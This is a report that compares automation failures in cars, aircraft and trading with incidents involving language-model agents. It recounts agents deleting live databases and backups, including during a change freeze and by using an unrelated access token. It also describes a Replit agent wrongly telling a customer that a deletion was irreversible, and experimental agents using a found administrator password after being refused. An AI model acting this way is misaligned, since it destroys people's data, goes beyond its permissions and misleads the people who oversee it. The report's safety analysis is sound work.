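Reporting requirements can help prevent crashes only indirectly, by leading to other remedies. Reports under NHTSA's order prompted the investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, and Tesla started work on its update the day after filing one of those reports. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they find out about. Ford's cars did not send the company direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and the NTSB thinks NHTSA's data is probably incomplete.

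## Comparisons across sectors and with newer AI systems

A fix that works for one machine may not suit another, so several researchers have looked for causes of failure that recur across industries. Their comparisons help show how far the lessons from cars, aircraft and trading systems apply to language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

### How the studies chose their cases

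Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, built a general framework from the Tempe crash alone, because so much information about it was public. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three problems from a well-known list of AI safety research topics and looked for real cases that matched them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, chose famous disasters in which earlier research had found organisational failings, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

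All these cases attracted attention because something went wrong. Suppose nine out of ten disasters had rushed schedules. That is important if only two in ten ordinary projects are rushed, but it explains little if nine in ten are. Macrae, Raji and Dobbe, and Kroll and colleagues did not systematically compare their cases with similar projects that avoided trouble, so their work is more useful for deciding what to inspect than for measuring how much each failing matters.

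### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae collected 48 documents about the Tempe crash: 18 from the NTSB's files, seven that Uber had published and 23 press reports. He labelled every factor they described, compared the labels and merged similar ones, using existing accident theories to refine the result. This gave him 24 patterns of failure, which he grouped under five sources of risk:

- Structural risks come from the way parts of a system affect one another. Uber could put new software on public roads without a defined set of track tests, so a programming mistake could quickly reach the street.
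- Organisational risks come from gaps in supervision, expertise and regulation, such as Uber's lack of a dedicated safety manager.
- Technological risks come from the machine's limits. In the three weeks before the crash, Uber's cars reportedly disengaged every one to three miles.
- Epistemic risks come from what people do not know. Nobody reportedly reviewed several near misses for days, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement.
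- Cultural risks come from an organisation's values and habits. In November 2017 Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed emergency braking from its software.

Uber told the NTSB that it wanted fewer false alarms, but the last example suggests that it also wanted a smoother ride. The reported disengagements cast some doubt on the explanation that Vasquez relaxed because the automation usually worked, though her familiar route may have been easier than most.

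Much of the evidence on Uber's culture comes from company sources who spoke to journalists, and the NTSB did not examine it. Macrae calls his framework provisional and applies it briefly to other cases, including a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, because the hospitals in the model's data sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent them home. Testing the model's accuracy on the same records would not have revealed this danger, though a doctor who knew the admission practice might have noticed it.

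### Accidents and the objective function

The list that Raji and Dobbe tested comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper treats an accident as harm that a system's designer did not intend, and sorts problems by where the design process went wrong. For example, the error may be in the objective function, the quantity that engineers train a system to maximise.

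Raji and Dobbe argue that such categories mainly cover what the developer controls and leave out much of what investigators find. For example, researchers have studied how to ensure that a person can interrupt an AI system, but the driver in the Williston crash could override Autopilot at any time and did not. A better objective function would not have corrected his overreliance on Autopilot or Tesla's weak checks on his attention.

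Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion requires. They write that the NTSB named Uber's safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, but the board listed it only as a contributing factor. Another case, IBM's Watson cancer adviser, cost a Texas hospital $62 million but was shut down before doctors relied on it to treat patients, so it was a failed project rather than an accident. Amodei and colleagues were also proposing research problems, which can be worth solving even if they do not describe past accidents well.

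Some failures do fit the developer's categories. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health-care model that estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their care. Because less money was spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers chose the wrong thing to predict, but the failure to catch this before hospitals used the model was also organisational.

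### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues identify six recurring failings. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they leave operators responsible for problems that designers should have solved.

Silicon Valley Bank is their clearest example of suppressed bad news. A test by its risk staff showed that higher interest rates would damage its bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

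A company cannot solve this just by appointing an official critic. In experiments, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was not genuine. Genuine dissent can fail too, as when engineers warned against launching Challenger but had no power to stop it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that managers commit in advance to acting on a warning. Large internet companies do this with an "error budget", a set amount of downtime after which teams delay new features. This works partly because outages are easy to count and cost the company money, which is less true of many harms from AI.

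The paper also rejects "questions of risk 'from AI'" as a framing. It argues that treating AI as a disaster in itself, or concentrating on hypothetical future inventions, distracts from how harm arises in real systems of people and machines. It criticises the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented, but leaves open whether Leveson's method will work for systems that engineers specify through examples instead of rules. Kroll and colleagues make a good case that organisations matter to AI safety, but a model's own behaviour may still pose a separate problem.

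### Differences between cars, aircraft and trading

| | Cars | Aircraft | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes | Under a second to prevent some losses; minutes to limit them |
| Who is harmed | Occupants and other road users | Mostly passengers and crew | The firm and other investors |
| Who investigates | Defect regulators; safety boards for selected crashes | Safety boards, under international rules | Financial regulators, which can also impose fines |
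| Are near misses shared? | Rarely | Often, through protected reports | Unclear; some appear in enforcement orders |
| Can operation stop safely? | Usually, but a stopped car can be a hazard | Not until it lands, though pilots can switch off some automation | Usually for one firm; many stopping together can worsen a crash |

These differences affect which remedies a sector can borrow. Macrae argues that AI needs legal protections for shared safety data, as aviation has. Pilots also have a personal reason to report a dangerous aircraft, because they may have to fly it again. Traders and remote assistants are not in physical danger, so they may need stronger incentives to report problems.

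Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, compares cars, medicine and the 737 MAX on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale. She puts the long-established 737 at the top level but the MAX's new control software at about level five or six. She made this estimate with hindsight, but it illustrates how an established product can make a new component seem more proven than it is. Waymo's later safety record weakens her claim that machine learning lacks the reasoning needed for ambiguous road scenes.

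### Language-model agents that deleted data

In February 2026 a coding agent was helping to move the computer systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a stored record of what exists. The record was out of date, and when the agent ran a command to delete everything listed in it, the live database and its automated backups were deleted. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026).

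*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites Alexey Grigorev's first-hand account, "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS". Unlike Vasquez, Grigorev presumably had considerable control over the system's design, including what the agent could delete. A single event could disable all the backups, just as one could disable all three of Air France 447's Pitot probes.

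In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent then told the customer that the deletion could not be reversed, but Replit's recovery function restored the data. A person who relied on the agent's account might have given up on recovering the data.

Kaya and colleagues tested how much of this damage depends on the agent and how much on the system around it. They first used a script to make 22 typical mistakes in four database systems. The vendors' minimum recommended backups reversed every loss of protected records. They then gave six small language models tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent losses ranged from 3 to 17 percent between models and from 0 to 15 percent between databases, so the choice of database mattered about as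 much as the choice of model.

More than half of those losses affected only a backup copy of one table, and larger models may behave differently. The researchers develop a database tool, but they registered their main tests in advance and published the records. Their results still support keeping backups where the agent cannot delete them.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a simple way to compare this with improving the model. If *P(F)* is the probability of a failure and *P(H | F, A)* is the probability that it leads to harm at a given level of automation *A*, then:

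*P(harm) = P(F) × P(H | F, A)*

Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 1,000. If backups and limits contain nine out of ten such mistakes, harm occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Making the agent ten times more reliable without those controls would give the same rate of harm. This calculation covers only harm that begins with a failure, so it would not explain much of the 2010 flash crash.

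Nobody can yet calculate how often agents cause such damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports, including 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. Of those 92, 87 (95 percent) caused real harm. That percentage can't be applied to agents' mistakes in general, because people have little reason to publicise a mistake that did no damage. The registry also does not count the tasks that agents completed safely.

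### Whether human review keeps pace

Companies often rely on people to check an AI agent's work before it takes effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

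The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. A rough calculation, which assumes that these shares and the volumes cover the same periods, shows what happened to the actual numbers:

| For every 100 changes at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
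| Human review with written comments | 39 | 65 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated review covered many of these, rising from about 19 to 84 percent of changes. This check may be weaker than it appears if the reviewing software tends to miss the same errors as the software that wrote the code.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and incidents. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may adopt it more slowly and have more time to adjust their reviews.

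### The case against applying these lessons to general-purpose AI

MCAS performed a single function, and Uber limited its test cars to mapped routes. A general-purpose agent may receive almost any request, so its developer cannot list all the conditions in which it will work or define a correct response to each. This makes it much harder to test the whole system beforehand, which is an aim of both Leveson's method and aircraft certification.

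An agent may also find a way around a safeguard, whereas MCAS could not look for another way to move the stabiliser once the Ethiopian pilots had used the cut-out switches. In April 2026 an agent working for the company PocketOS had trouble with its login details during a test task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents with restricted permissions found and used an administrator's password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected a command. One model did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

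*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Incident reports and human review work less well if the system hides its mistakes. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Kroll and colleagues criticise, also worry about future systems that people could not correct after a first serious failure. Aviation became safer partly because people learned from many crashes, but they could not learn from repeated failures of such a system.

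This seriously limits what past accidents can teach. None of the machines in the earlier cases tried to defeat its supervisors, so those cases cannot show whether the usual remedies would work against one that did. However, the agents in the database experiment mostly used the password to finish the work they had been given, and removing the password from the table would have stopped them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself recommends layers of defence, staged release and safety testing for accidents. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether accidents are the main danger than about how to prevent them.

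### Which lessons depend on a bounded task

Several remedies used in cars, aircraft and trading depend on a clear description of the job. A carmaker can block driver assistance on unsuitable roads only if it knows which roads are suitable. A trading firm can limit its total position because it knows roughly how much it should own. Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because both do the same task and people agree on what counts as a crash. A general-purpose agent has no single equivalent of the suitable roads, the expected position, or the shared task and agreed definition of a crash.

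Other remedies depend much less on the task. A company can keep backups out of an agent's reach, retest the whole system after changing the model, and measure whether reviewers have time to do their work. It can also give staff authority to stop an agent before they know what is wrong, which Knight Capital had not clearly done. Stopping an agent can itself do damage, for example by leaving a half-moved database unusable, so the company also needs to plan and practise the recovery.

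A company can also narrow a general-purpose agent's task by limiting which files, accounts and commands it can use. When Kaya and colleagues restricted their agents' permissions, losses fell in six of the eight database systems they tested, though the effect was clear in only two. The agents could still delete individual records, because ordinary work sometimes requires it. Tighter limits would prevent more damage, but they would also remove some of the flexibility that leads companies to choose a general-purpose agent.
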